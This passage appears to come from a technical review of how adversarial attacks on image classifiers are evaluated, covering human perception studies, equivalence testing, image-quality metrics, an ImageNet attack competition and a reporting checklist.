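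This screening favours people who are good at spotting edits, which could make attacks look more visible than they would be to the general public. The effect seems small. In one experiment, Fazlija and colleagues also included seven people who had got only four of the six pairs right, which moved the average rating of altered images from −1.67 to −1.65.

All the participants knew that some images had been modified, and they were looking for signs of it. The results therefore apply to viewers with a reason to be suspicious, such as content moderators. Someone scrolling past the same images would probably notice less.

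### Why the study needs real photographs

Viewers who are looking for modifications also distrust genuine photographs, so their ratings of altered images are hard to interpret without ratings of genuine ones for comparison. In *SCOOTER*, genuine photographs received an average rating of only 0.87 across all the experiments, well short of +2.

The same problem affects yes-or-no studies. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) tested a restricted attack on models that answer questions about images. People labelled 25 attacked and 25 clean images as "perturbed" or "clean". They detected 42% of the attacked images at a perturbation budget of 16, and 27.4% at a budget of 8. A 42% detection rate shows that the attack is hard to see only if people would call far more than 42% of plainly damaged images perturbed, and if they also call about 42% of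 clean images perturbed, as they would if they were guessing. At the smaller budget, people also labelled the clean images less accurately, so they were closer to guessing than the drop in detections alone would suggest.

A second task in the same paper shows how instructions can determine a result. Ten people each saw 40 images, ten from each of four attacks, and had to pick the 20 that looked most perturbed. They thought exactly half were perturbed, although every image came from an attack. Because each person had to pick half the images, the four attacks' selection rates must average 50% regardless of image quality. Two of the attacks had rates of about 30%, which shows that their images looked cleaner than the others', but not that 70% of them would pass as genuine.

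Fazlija and colleagues prefer a five-point scale to a yes-or-no answer because it separates mild suspicion from certainty. The scale also lets them compare average ratings, but they still have to decide how close two averages must be for an attack to count as imperceptible.

### Equivalence testing

Many researchers would compare the two averages with an ordinary significance test, which measures how surprising the data would be if there were no difference. Such a test can provide evidence of a difference, but not evidence that there is none.

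Suppose eight viewers rate real photographs 0.5 points higher than altered ones on average, with a standard error (the typical distance between such an estimate and the true value) of 0.4. The gap is only 1.25 standard errors, which is not significant, but this doesn't show that the attack is imperceptible, because the same data are compatible with a true gap of more than a full point. Small, noisy studies are the most likely to produce a non-significant result, so treating such a result as proof of imperceptibility gives researchers an incentive to recruit too few people.

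An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. Let $\Delta$ be the true gap, the average rating of real images minus that of altered ones, and let 0.2 be the largest gap that the researcher will tolerate. The method that Fazlija and colleagues use, two one-sided tests, starts from two hypotheses that would each make the attack fail:

$$H_1: \Delta \le -0.2 \qquad\qquad H_2: \Delta \ge 0.2$$

If $\hat\Delta$ is the measured gap and SE its standard error, the test statistics are

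$$t_1 = \frac{\hat\Delta + 0.2}{\mathrm{SE}} \qquad\qquad t_2 = \frac{\hat\Delta - 0.2}{\mathrm{SE}}$$

The researcher can claim equivalence only by rejecting both hypotheses, which requires $t_1$ to be well above zero and $t_2$ well below it. At the usual 5% level, both are rejected exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies inside ±0.2.

The study with eight viewers fails the equivalence test because its $t_2$ is +0.75. A study that measured a gap of 0.05 with a standard error of 0.05 would pass, with test statistics of 5 and −3. If a much larger study measured the same gap with a standard error of 0.02, an ordinary test would find a significant difference, but the study would still pass the equivalence test because the gap, though real, would be too small to matter under the chosen margin.

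The standard error takes some care to compute, because 50 people who give 100 ratings each don't provide 5,000 independent judgements. Some people are more suspicious than others, and some photographs look odd to everyone. Fazlija and colleagues therefore use a linear mixed-effects model. In its simplest form, the rating of image $i$ by person $p$ is

$$R_{pi} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 A_i + u_p + v_i + e_{pi}$$

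where $A_i$ is 1 for an altered image and 0 for a real one, $u_p$ is the person's general leniency, $v_i$ is how real the image looks to everyone, and $e_{pi}$ is what remains. The estimated gap is $-\beta_1$.

### Where the 0.2 margin came from

Fazlija and colleagues derived the margin of 0.2 from their first three experiments, which had 61 to 74 participants each. For each experiment, they randomly drew 50 million groups of 50 participants and computed each group's average ratings. The average for real photographs varied most in the first experiment, from 0.748 to 1.114 around an overall mean of 0.921. The group furthest from that mean differed by 0.193, which rounds to 0.2. Because the groups' averages varied little, they also recommended using 50 participants per attack.

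This procedure makes the groups look more consistent than independent samples would be, because any two groups of 50 drawn from the same 74 people must share at least 26 members. The averages had a standard deviation of 0.036 in the first experiment, but correcting for the overlap gives about 0.063 for independent groups of 50. Fifty participants may still be enough, but the simulation is weaker evidence for that than it seems.

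Another weakness of the margin is that it is based on how much average ratings fluctuated, while an equivalence margin should be based on the smallest difference that matters for the purpose. A platform whose moderators inspect every upload might need a different margin from one that relies on occasional complaints. For these six attacks, the choice makes no practical difference because the smallest gap is more than five times the margin.

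### What the viewers saw

| Attack | How it changes the image | Participants | Attack success rate | Altered images | Real images | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | Diffusion model | 50 | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| ACA | Diffusion model | 50 | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |
| SemAdv | Shifts hue and saturation | 74 | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| DiffAttack | Diffusion model | 50 | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
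| cAdv | Recolours chosen regions | 61 | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| NCF | Recolours objects from a library of real colours | 61 | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |

All six attacks failed the equivalence test, and viewers could tell the altered images from the real ones by a wide margin. The failures alone don't prove that viewers could see the difference, because an imprecise study would fail too. But the p-values for $H_2$ all round to 1.000, so a test in the opposite direction would reject the claim that the gap is 0.2 or less.

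Zhang, Zhang and Wischik (2023), who introduced AdvPP in *Constructing Semantics-Aware Adversarial Examples with a Probabilistic Perspective*, say that people have difficulty detecting its changes. AdvPP came closest to passing as real, but its average rating was still on the "modified" side of the scale, and it fooled the classifier on only 241 of 2,966 photographs. NCF fooled the classifier on more than eleven times as many, but its strong, often implausible colours made it the easiest attack to spot.

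Newer and more complex methods didn't always produce better images. SemAdv, the oldest and simplest of the six, tries up to 1,000 shifts of hue and saturation until one works. Its results often look slightly grey, but it had a smaller gap than DiffAttack, which tends to smooth textures unrealistically and garble text. AdvPP sharpens edges and deforms backgrounds, and ACA often renders the main object in an abstract style.

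The altered images also affected how people judged the real ones. Genuine photographs averaged about 0.9 to 1.0 in four of the experiments, but 0.72 when shown alongside ACA images and 0.59 alongside AdvPP images. Participants took longer in those two experiments, about 23 minutes instead of 18 or 19. Fazlija and colleagues think the less obvious fakes made people scrutinise every image. Each experiment had different participants, which may account for some of the shift. Whatever the cause, the real images' average varied by 0.44 points across experiments, more than twice the margin, so researchers can't reuse a baseline from another study.

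The participants rated the pictures for modification but didn't name what each one showed. The study therefore tests realism but not whether the altered images keep their original labels. This omission matters most for ACA because it redraws so much of the scene. Asking participants to label a sample of the images would address it.

### Whether a hardened classifier made the images worse

The classifier in these experiments was a ResNet-50, a common type of network, that other researchers had trained to resist changes of up to 4/255 in every pixel value. Fazlija and colleagues chose it so that attacks would have to go beyond the usual small perturbations. They used the photographs it classified correctly with the highest confidence, about three per class, which also made the attacks harder. They observe that the recolouring attacks looked less extreme in the papers that introduced them, and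 suggest that the hardened classifier or those papers' choice of flattering examples could explain the difference.

To test whether their result depends on this classifier, the researchers ran the finished images through four ordinary ones. For each image, they counted how many of the four misclassified it and compared the count with the image's average human rating. The rank correlations were close to zero for every attack, ranging from −0.16 for DiffAttack to 0.08 for cAdv. They conclude that the visibility of the changes isn't specific to one classifier.

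This check is inconclusive because all the images were made to fool the hardened network. Among those images, the ones that transfer more widely look neither better nor worse, but images made to fool an ordinary classifier from the start might look different. Testing that would require new images and new ratings, which Fazlija and colleagues decided against because of the cost.

ACA's transfer results are also hard to interpret. An ordinary ResNet-50 correctly classified 98.9% of the source photographs but only 26.6% of ACA's altered versions, the lowest figure for any of the six attacks. Accuracy may have been this low because ACA's changes work on many classifiers, or because some of its pictures no longer show the original object clearly.

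In a small 2026 study, Shaar and colleagues showed eight people images one at a time, 50 from each of four attacks and 50 clean ones, and asked whether each was original or modified. The attacks were computed on undefended classifiers.

| Images | Judged original |
|---|---|
| Clean photographs | 91.5% |
| DiffAttack | 57.0% |
| GI-FGSM | 19.2% |
| LTA | 19.0% |
| P2FA | 11.5% |

DiffAttack did much better here than in *SCOOTER*, where it averaged −1.39, as expected if the hardened classifier forces larger changes. But Shaar and colleagues also mixed DiffAttack's images with those of three more visible attacks, which may have made DiffAttack's look good by comparison, whereas each *SCOOTER* participant saw only one attack. They describe their study as a directional signal because it had so few participants.

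Even in this easier test, DiffAttack's images didn't pass as real. Viewers judged 57% of them to be real, compared with 91.5% of clean photographs. This comparison is more useful than the 50% chance level that Shaar and colleagues give, because the two rates would be about equal if viewers couldn't tell the two kinds of image apart. A hardened classifier may therefore explain part of the visible damage in *SCOOTER*, but probably not all of it.

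Fazlija and colleagues ran a seventh study on GA-DMI-FSA, an attack designed to transfer to unseen classifiers while changing the image as little as possible. It worked on only 108 of the 2,966 photographs, and its images also failed to pass as real. Viewers rated them −0.52 on average, the same as AdvPP's, and rated real images 0.49.

The gap of about one point is large enough to show that the images look different. But the published p-values imply a standard error of about 0.21, so the 90% confidence interval extends roughly 0.35 points in each direction. That is so wide that the attack would have failed even if both kinds of image had received the same average rating. Researchers trying to demonstrate imperceptibility should check in advance that the expected interval can fit inside the margin, and recruit more people if it can't.

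### Replacing viewers with GPT-4o

A full *SCOOTER* study costs about £215 ($293) per attack, so Fazlija and colleagues also tested cheaper substitutes, including GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that accepts images and text. They turned the participants' instructions into a prompt and had the model rate each image separately on the same scale. Rating 2,966 images this way would cost about $4.90 at June 2025 prices.

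The next table compares the automated and human results. GPT-4o's accuracy is the share of altered images it rated negatively. The other columns cover two image-quality scores and the amount of data they are based on.

| Attack | Gap in human ratings | GPT-4o accuracy | TOPIQ's rank correlation with ratings | Human ratings per image | Fréchet distance | Successful images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
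| AdvPP | 1.11 | 29.5% | 0.10 | 10.4 | 1,865 | 241 |
| ACA | 1.87 | 61.4% | 0.14 | 2.3 | 793 | 1,270 |
| SemAdv | 1.98 | 89.1% | 0.46 | 8.8 | 1,329 | 422 |
| DiffAttack | 2.39 | 88.7% | 0.27 | 2.2 | 696 | 1,341 |
| cAdv | 2.59 | 90.2% | −0.06 | 3.4 | 548 | 914 |
| NCF | 2.72 | 94.7% | 0.13 | 1.7 | 147 | 2,736 |

GPT-4o gave 95.8% of the real photographs a positive rating, so it rarely mistook one for an altered image. It detected most images from the four attacks that people found easiest to spot. It did badly on AdvPP, rating those images +0.50 on average, whereas people rated them −0.52.

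If GPT-4o rates most of an attack's images as modified, people will very likely notice too, so the researcher can skip the human study. A good rating is much weaker evidence that people will take the images for real, because AdvPP got one and its images still didn't pass as real to viewers. These results also come from one model and one prompt. Newer models may do better, but researchers would have to compare them with human ratings before relying on them.

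### Image-quality scores

Fazlija and colleagues compared 15 full-reference metrics with the average human rating of each altered image. TOPIQ, a learned metric that weighs distortions according to the image's content, did best on four of the six attacks, but its rank correlation with the ratings exceeded 0.3 only on SemAdv. PSNR did best on NCF, with a correlation of 0.15, and PieAPP, another learned metric, did best on cAdv, with 0.17.

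These correlations are far below the 0.885 that PSNR reached in the larger side-by-side study of restricted attacks. One reason is that participants here never saw the source image, while a full-reference metric penalises every departure from it. Each correlation also covers images from only one attack, so it leaves out the easy comparisons between mild and severe attacks.

The human averages are also very noisy. NCF's 61 participants gave 3,050 ratings to 1,839 different altered images, or fewer than two per image. If a share $s$ of the variance in single ratings comes from real differences between images, and each image has $k$ ratings, even a perfect metric can reach a correlation of only about

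$$\sqrt{\frac{k\,s}{1+(k-1)\,s}}$$

If $s$ is 0.25, a value chosen for illustration, the ceiling is about 0.60 for NCF and 0.88 for AdvPP. The low correlations for NCF, DiffAttack and ACA therefore understate how well the metrics work, but the metrics are probably still not good. The AdvPP result is stronger evidence against them, because each image had more than ten ratings and TOPIQ's correlation still reached only 0.10.

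### Fréchet distance and the number of images

The most striking disagreement was between Fréchet distance and human ratings. Fazlija and colleagues computed the distance with features from DINOv2, a network trained without labels, instead of the Inception features used for FID. NCF, the attack that people spotted most easily, got by far the best score, and AdvPP got the worst. Across the six attacks, the rank correlation between Fréchet distance and the gap in human ratings is −0.94, which means the metric ranked the attacks in nearly the opposite order to people.

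Much of this reversal may come from differences in the size of the image sets. Fréchet distance tends to be higher for smaller sets, and NCF had eleven times as many successful images as AdvPP. Fazlija and colleagues say they used all the real and generated images, and describe no correction for the difference in numbers. Attacks with fewer images tend to have worse scores, with a rank correlation of 0.83.

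A hypothetical attack that changes nothing shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose that it "succeeds" on a random $n$ of the $N$ source photographs, and that a researcher compares those $n$ unchanged pictures with the full collection. The first term of the Fréchet formula, the squared distance between the two means, then has an expected value of

$$\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma)\left(\frac{1}{n} - \frac{1}{N}\right)$$

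where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the features in the full collection. With $N$ at 2,966, this is about 130 times larger for 241 images than for 2,736. The covariance term suffers as well. Even the smallest DINOv2 model describes an image with 384 numbers, and 241 images can vary in at most 240 independent directions. With about three photographs per class, 241 images also leave out at least three quarters of the 995 classes in the collection.

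Two other distribution-level metrics in the same paper give less extreme results. The usual estimator of kernel distance doesn't rise systematically as image sets get smaller, and SemAdv scored best on it, followed by AdvPP and then NCF. SemAdv also came first on sliced Wasserstein distance, with AdvPP and NCF tied for second. The rank correlation between kernel distance and the human gap is 0.2, so the ranking is no longer reversed, but it still agrees poorly with viewers. For example, NCF scores much better on kernel distance than ACA and DiffAttack, although people found its images easier to spot than those of either method.

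A fairer test would draw the same number of images from each attack, ideally made from the same source photographs, and recompute every score. *SCOOTER*'s public data include the images and the individual ratings, so another team could do this without recruiting more viewers.

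## Comparing attacks at equal visual quality

Among the six attacks tested in *SCOOTER*, AdvPP was the hardest to spot but rarely fooled the classifier, while NCF usually fooled it but was the easiest to spot. These results don't show which attack is better. AdvPP might look as bad as NCF if its designers tuned it to succeed as often, and NCF might look much cleaner if it altered only the photographs that are easiest to attack. A fair comparison holds either success rate or visual quality fixed, or shows how much quality each attack loses as its success rate rises.

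### Curves, thresholds and matched success rates

Researchers usually compare transfer attacks at the same perturbation budget, often 16/255. In tests by Dai and colleagues, OPS had almost twice PGD's LPIPS at that budget but succeeded three times as often. They then varied the budget from 2/255 to 32/255 and plotted success against quality for each attack. At the same success rate, stronger attacks scored better on almost every quality measure. A stronger attack's noise looks worse at equal budgets, but the attack needs a smaller budget to reach a given success rate, which more than offsets the difference.

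The success rate is an average over eight classifiers, including the substitute that the attacks had full access to. If PGD fooled the substitute every time, its average of 32% would mean only about 22% on the other seven. Attacks matched on this average are therefore only roughly matched on how well they transfer.

Varying the budget also gives a baseline for methods meant to produce cleaner images. Dai and colleagues propose one such method, ST, which penalises the largest change to any pixel value. At a budget of 16/255, it lowered LPIPS by 17% on average without reducing success. Because a smaller budget also lowers LPIPS, they compared ST with the original attacks across the whole range of budgets, and report that it improved the curve for all seven attacks.

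Another kind of curve keeps one set of finished images and varies the quality limit. For $N$ attempted images and a score $Q$ where higher is better, it plots

$$S(q) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[f(x'_i) \neq y_i \ \text{ and } \ Q(x_i, x'_i) \ge q\right]$$

An image counts as a success only if it fools the classifier and meets the limit $q$. Failures stay in $N$, so skipping difficult images can't improve an attack's result. Each point on this curve is the success rate at a fixed quality threshold.

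The curve can understate the strength of an attack that uses its whole budget when a smaller change would have worked. PGD, for example, normally returns the image from its last step. Hameed and György (2021), in *Perceptually Constrained Adversarial Attacks*, instead kept the image from the successful step with the highest SSIM. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, this raised success at an SSIM of 0.8 or more by about 6 to 11%, depending on the defence.

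Each way of reporting hides something:

- A budget curve usually plots average quality, so a few ruined images can disappear among many clean ones.
- A fixed threshold treats a near miss like a destroyed image, and the choice of threshold can decide the winner. On handwritten digits, three of the attacks that Hameed and György tested were about equally successful up to an SSIM limit of 0.8, but not above it.
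- Quality at a fixed success rate leaves out any attack that never reaches that rate. It may also compare different images, since two attacks that each succeed half the time may succeed on different halves.

A threshold is most useful for attacks that see only the classifier's label. Many of them start from an image that the classifier already gets wrong and move it towards the source, so they have a "success" from the beginning. What matters is how close they get with a given number of queries. Khine, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, report an SSIM above 0.99 and an LPIPS below 0.01 after 5,000 queries, along with high success rates under strict perceptual limits. Applied to individual images, those two figures would give the rule

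$$f(x') \neq y, \qquad \mathrm{SSIM}(x,x') \ge 0.99, \qquad \mathrm{LPIPS}(x,x') \le 0.01$$

An average SSIM above 0.99 is a weaker claim than this rule, because some of the images can still fall below the limit.

Most attacks that work through an image generator couldn't meet such a limit. In the comparison by Shaar and colleagues, photographs that were only encoded and decoded already had an SSIM of 0.843. Khine and colleagues avoid most of this loss by adding only the difference between two decoded pictures to the source:

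$$x' = x + G(z) - G(z_s)$$

Here $G$ is the decoder, $z_s$ the code of the source image and $z$ the altered code. Much of the reconstruction error appears in both decoded images, so it cancels. If the code doesn't change, the result is exactly the source image.

### The selection error in averages over successes

Many papers average quality over successful images only, which can reverse a comparison. In this invented example, two attacks each try the same 100 photographs:

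| | Successes | Mean LPIPS over its own successes | Mean LPIPS on the 30 images where both succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 100 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Attack B | 30, the easiest | 0.04 | 0.04 |

On the images where both attacks succeed, A makes smaller changes than B. A's overall average LPIPS is higher, at 0.10 against 0.04, only because A also succeeds on 70 difficult photographs where B fails, and its average on those is 0.13. A is better in both success and quality, but the usual summary presents the choice between the two attacks as a trade-off.

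Averaging over all 100 images can make the error worse. If B returns the unaltered photograph whenever it fails, those 70 images have an LPIPS of zero and B's average falls to 0.012. *A Perceptual Distortion Reduction Framework* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) plots success against SSIM averaged over all 1,000 test images, and the meaning of such a plot depends on what each attack returns when it fails. A safer summary is the median distance, counting each failure as infinitely far from the source. B's median is then infinite because B fails on most of the images, while A's is finite.

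The direct remedy is to compare quality on the images where both attacks succeed. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, 2026) does this for attacks that limit the sum of all changes to an image, the $\ell_1$ norm. On ImageNet photographs, the changes can total at most 20, where each value ranges from 0 for black to 1 for white. An attack could reach this limit by turning 20 values from black to white. Shirian and colleagues also cap the change to any single value. With a cap of 4/255, an attack has to spread the same total over at least 1,275 values.

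The cap made each attack succeed slightly less often, so the capped and uncapped versions succeeded on different sets of photographs. The table compares two ways of measuring the change in LPIPS, using 766 photographs that the classifier originally got right.

| Attack and cap | Success without cap | Success with cap | Difference between the two median LPIPS scores | Median change on shared successes |
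|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD-ℓ1, 4/255 | 89.4% | 85.5% | −0.0106 | −0.0105 |
| SLIDE, 8/255 | 86.6% | 83.7% | −0.0025 | −0.0019 |
| FMN-ℓ1, 8/255 | 90.1% | 88.6% | −0.0016 | −0.0012 |

The improvement remains on the shared images, so changes in which images the attacks succeed on don't fully explain it. For SLIDE and FMN-ℓ1, though, comparing separate medians makes the improvement look about 30% larger than it does on the shared images. Selection may not account for all of that gap, because the median of the differences can differ from the difference between the medians even on identical images. Shirian and colleagues also point out that a lower LPIPS doesn't show that people would find the changes harder to see.

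They also compared the attacks at equal total change. For each photograph on which the capped attack succeeded, they reran the uncapped attack with the capped image's total change as its budget. Uncapped APGD-ℓ1 still succeeded on 97% of these photographs, but its largest change to a single value was typically 0.457, against 0.016 with the cap. The cap therefore spread the changes more widely rather than just reducing their total.

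Comparing attacks only on images where both succeed leaves out the difficult images on which only the stronger attack succeeds. With many attacks, the weakest one limits which images remain. It is better to compare attacks in pairs, state how many images both succeed on, and report each attack's full success rate.

### Building the quality limit into the attack

An attack can also aim for a quality level from the start, which brings its images near the level at which an evaluator wants to compare them. SSIM is the simpler case. Hameed and György replace the usual limit on pixel distance with a minimum SSIM:

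$$\min_{\delta}\ \ell(x,\delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{SSIM}(x, x+\delta) \ge \zeta$$

The loss $\ell$ is positive while the classifier still scores the correct class highest and zero once another class overtakes it. SSIM is hard to optimise as a whole, so the attack sets separate minimums for its luminance factor and its contrast-structure factor. The attack alternates between changing the image to reduce the loss plus a weighted penalty for falling short of the minimums, and updating the weights. The weight on a minimum rises when the image violates it and falls when the image meets it, since a lower weight leaves more room to attack the classifier.

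Yang and colleagues use a similar weight, adjusted separately for each image:

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \lambda_k - \eta\,(\mathrm{SSIM}(x, x'_k) - T)$$

where $T$ is the target quality and $\eta$ a step size. The weight rises when SSIM is below the target and falls when it is above. This suits a collection in which some photographs lie close to the classifier's boundary and need only a small change, while others lie far from it.

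Hameed and György tested their SSIM attack on a digit classifier trained to resist changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. PGD limited to changes of that size succeeded on only 7% of the test images, while the SSIM attack and the older elastic net attack succeeded on nearly all of them. The images from these two attacks could differ greatly in quality, however. For one handwritten 3, the elastic net attack and a version of the SSIM attack produced images at almost the same $L_1$, $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ distances from the source. The elastic net image had an SSIM of 0.39 and was nearly unrecognisable, while the other had an SSIM of 0.58 and was still easy to read.

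They found a similar problem when they increased PGD's budget on CIFAR-10. One defended classifier's accuracy fell from about 46% at 8/255 to 14% at 20/255, but part of the attack's apparent success came from images that no longer showed their original subject. Pictures of aeroplanes and deer had come to resemble a frog, a dog and a bird.

With a minimum SSIM of 0.9, the SSIM attack's success rate against the strongest of three defences was about 20 percentage points higher than the elastic net attack's. This is partly because the SSIM attack optimises the same score that sets the limit. Hameed and György judged by eye that changes could still be visible at an SSIM of 0.95 or more, so the 0.9 limit doesn't guarantee that changes are invisible. They also judged that an SSIM of about 0.7 was enough to keep a CIFAR-10 image recognisable.

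### Attacks bounded by LPIPS, and a test with viewers

*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* goes further by using LPIPS as the bound and then measuring how visible the resulting images are. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi posed the attack as

$$\max_{x'}\ \max_{i \neq y}\big(z_i(x') - z_y(x')\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\phi(x) - \phi(x')\|_2 \le \epsilon$$

where $z_i$ is the classifier's raw score for class $i$, $y$ is the correct class and $\phi$ collects the scaled responses of a network's layers. This version of LPIPS has no fitted weights and takes a square root at the end, so its values aren't comparable with the usual LPIPS scores.

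An attacker can enforce an $L_\infty$ bound by clipping each pixel value separately. This doesn't work for an LPIPS bound, because every pixel affects many network responses at once. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore developed two attacks. One of them, perceptual projected gradient descent (PPGD), approximates the network as linear near the current image and calculates which small step raises the classifier's loss most for a given change in $\phi$. If the step leaves the permitted region, the attack moves the image back inside.

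The Lagrangian perceptual attack (LPA) uses a penalty instead:

$$\max_{x'}\ \mathcal{L}(x') - \lambda \max\big(0,\ \|\phi(x') - \phi(x)\|_2 - \epsilon\big)$$

with $\mathcal{L}$ for the difference in class scores above. The penalty is zero inside the bound and grows outside it. The attack begins with $\lambda$ at 0.01, and multiplies it by ten whenever a round of optimisation ends outside the bound. If the image is still outside after five rounds, LPA pulls it back as PPGD does.

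The study measured visibility by showing Mechanical Turk workers a source image and its adversarial example in random order, each for one second, with a blank screen for a quarter of a second between them. The workers then said whether the images were the same or different. The study collected about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs, covering the two LPIPS attacks and five others, each at three strengths. When the two images were identical, workers called them different 4.1% of the time.

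In each cell below, the first figure is the share of pairs that participants called different, and the second is the attack's published success rate. The JPEG attack alters the frequencies that JPEG compression stores, StAdv shifts pixels slightly, and ReColorAdv changes colours.

| Attack | Weakest setting | Middle setting | Strongest setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| $L_\infty$ | 7% / 30.4% | 11% / 44.3% | 39% / 55.7% |
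| $L_2$ | 8% / 40.6% | 12% / 59.0% | 51% / 88.5% |
| JPEG | 6% / 19.5% | 16% / 25.2% | 51% / 44.0% |
| StAdv | 8% / 28.1% | 17% / 34.7% | 37% / 55.4% |
| ReColorAdv | 14% / 14.8% | 42% / 30.8% | 75% / 71.1% |
| PPGD | 7% / 47.9% | 9% / 68.6% | 25% / 91.8% |
| LPA | 14% / 76.5% | 27% / 98.4% | 45% / 100.0% |

Laidlaw and colleagues describe the settings in each column as similarly visible, but visibility in the middle column ranges from 9% to 42%. Comparing cells with similar visibility, wherever they are in the table, is safer. By that comparison, the two LPIPS attacks are the strongest, and $L_2$ is the strongest of the other five. PPGD at 9% visibility succeeds more often than $L_2$ at 12%.

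The paper's figures don't support its claim that LPA is by far the strongest attack at a given visibility. At the same LPIPS bound of 0.5, LPA succeeds 98.4% of the time and PPGD 68.6%, but participants noticed LPA's changes three times as often, so the shared bound didn't make the attacks equally visible. Linear interpolation between PPGD's middle and strongest settings gives a success rate of about 76% when 14% of pairs look different, which is level with LPA. When 25% of pairs look different, LPA has only a small lead.

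The success rates have two further problems. Each attack was tested on a classifier trained to resist that same attack, so a high rate may mean that the attack is strong or that training against it works poorly. The rates for the middle setting also match 100% minus the classifier's accuracy almost exactly, which suggests they include photographs the classifier got wrong before any attack. Counting only photographs it originally got right would lower the success rate of $L_2$ from 59.0% to about 46% and that of PPGD from 68.6% to about 59%, while LPA's would stay at about 98%.

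Another table in the paper reports results for all seven attacks at their middle settings on the same classifiers. For a classifier trained on LPIPS-bounded images, accuracy fell from 72.6% without an attack to 29.2% under PPGD, 2.4% under LPA, and 37.7% under $L_2$, again the strongest of the other five. This supports the main ranking, although the visibility figures apply only roughly here because participants judged images made against other classifiers.

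The correlation of 0.94 between AlexNet-based LPIPS and visibility also comes from averages, one for each combination of attack and strength. It is evidence that LPIPS can roughly rank kinds of attack by visibility, but much weaker evidence that it can predict in which individual images a viewer would notice the attack. An attacker who optimises LPIPS can weaken the relationship further.

### What the 2021 ImageNet competition rewarded

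A contest has to combine success and quality into one number, and the formula determines what kind of attack wins. Chen, Mao and colleagues (2021), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition*, describe a contest that drew 3,007 submissions from around a hundred teams. Entrants altered photographs without access to the target classifiers' parameters. In the first two stages, a program calculated

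$$100 \times \mathrm{ASR} \times \sqrt{1 - \frac{\min(\mathrm{FID}, 200)}{200}} \times \sqrt{1 - 2(\mathrm{LPIPS}_c - 0.2)}$$

where ASR is the success rate and $\mathrm{LPIPS}_c$ is LPIPS after raising any value below 0.2 to 0.2 and lowering any above 0.7 to 0.7. The organisers included LPIPS to stop entrants from submitting unrelated pictures from the internet, which could fool a classifier and still look natural.

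Fine improvements in quality added little to the score under this formula. An LPIPS of 0.05 scored no higher than one of 0.20. For an attack with 80% success and an LPIPS below 0.2, halving FID from 20 to 10 raised the score from 75.9 to 78.0, about as much as raising the success rate by two percentage points.

People decided the final ranking, on 5,000 new photographs. Five annotators compared each successful image with its source. A majority vote determined whether its meaning had survived ($S_s$ is 1 if so and 0 if not), and the average of their quality grades gave $S_q$. The total was

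$$\sum_{\text{successful } x'} S_s(x') \times \frac{S_q(x')}{5}$$

The published description grades quality from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). With that scale, the formula would give uglier images higher scores, so the organisers presumably reversed the scale when scoring. Because annotators saw both images, the contest tested label preservation and quality relative to the source, but not realism.

A failed attack adds nothing to this total, so the selection error doesn't affect it. But even a successful attack with the worst quality grade earned a fifth of a point if the image's meaning survived, so an entrant always scored higher by fooling the classifier with an ugly image than by leaving the photograph unchanged.

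The winning team's final score was 2,210 and the runner-up's was 2,114. The scores suggest that the runner-up came close by fooling the classifier more often, even though its images had lower visual quality. Its successful images scored an average of 2.3 out of 5, against 2.85 for the winners. Combined with the totals, these averages imply success rates of about 92% for the runner-up and 78% for the winners. Chen and colleagues instead attribute the runner-up's place to good visual quality, because it had the lowest success rate of the top five in both earlier stages.

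The contest winners, Liu, Zhang and Zhang, cite a 24% lead in average quality in *Towards Transferable Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Minimum Changes* (2022). That average covers only successful images, so the selection error could affect it. The runner-up succeeded on more images, and the extra ones may have included difficult photographs that needed larger changes. The winners' lead of about 4.5% in the total score is a sounder comparison.

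Although the contest was for unrestricted attacks, the winning entry used ordinary $L_\infty$ perturbations and chose a separate budget for each photograph. It started with a budget of 4 steps out of 255 and raised it through 6, 8, 12, 16 and 32 to a maximum of 64. After each attempt, it tested the image on a group of classifiers that it hadn't used to compute the perturbation. It stopped once they gave the correct class a probability below 1%, on the assumption that the image would then fool the unseen target too.

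This avoids using a large budget on easy photographs. In later tests at the same average quality reward, Liu and colleagues' method succeeded up to 16 percentage points more often than the same attack with one budget for all images.

### A reporting checklist

- Attack only images that the classifier gets right, and keep every failure in the denominator of the success rate.
- Test all the attacks on the same classifiers, and report the substitute separately from the unseen targets.
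- Show success over a range of budgets or quality limits. If one threshold has to do, choose it before seeing the results.
- For attacks that query the classifier, give the number of queries.
- Compare quality on the images where both attacks succeed, and say how many there are.
- Compare any method that claims cleaner images with the original attack at a smaller budget.
- Include at least one quality score that none of the attacks optimised.
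- Ask people to label and rate a sample at the settings used for the comparison, with some unaltered images mixed in.

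## Whether degraded or unnatural images make classifiers err

An attack lowers an image's quality, as any noise would, and also pushes the classifier's scores in a direction that the attacker chose. Either effect can cause an error, and an evaluator can't use PSNR, SSIM or LPIPS to determine which one did. Even a carefully run comparison of attacks therefore doesn't show why the classifier failed.

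### The same noise with and without aim

A linear classifier lets us calculate the two effects separately. Suppose it answers "bear" if the weighted total of the image's numbers, with weights $w_i$, is above some threshold. An attacker who moves every number by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the total by

$$\epsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \epsilon \|w\|_1$$

If a coin toss decides each sign instead, the average shift is zero, and the typical shift is

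$$\epsilon \sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2} = \epsilon \|w\|_2$$

which is much smaller because most of the pushes cancel. When all $n$ weights have the same magnitude, the first shift is $\sqrt{n}$ times the second. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, $n$ is 150,528 and the ratio is about 388. The two altered photographs still have identical $L_2$, $L_\infty$ and PSNR, because those measures ignore the signs of the changes.

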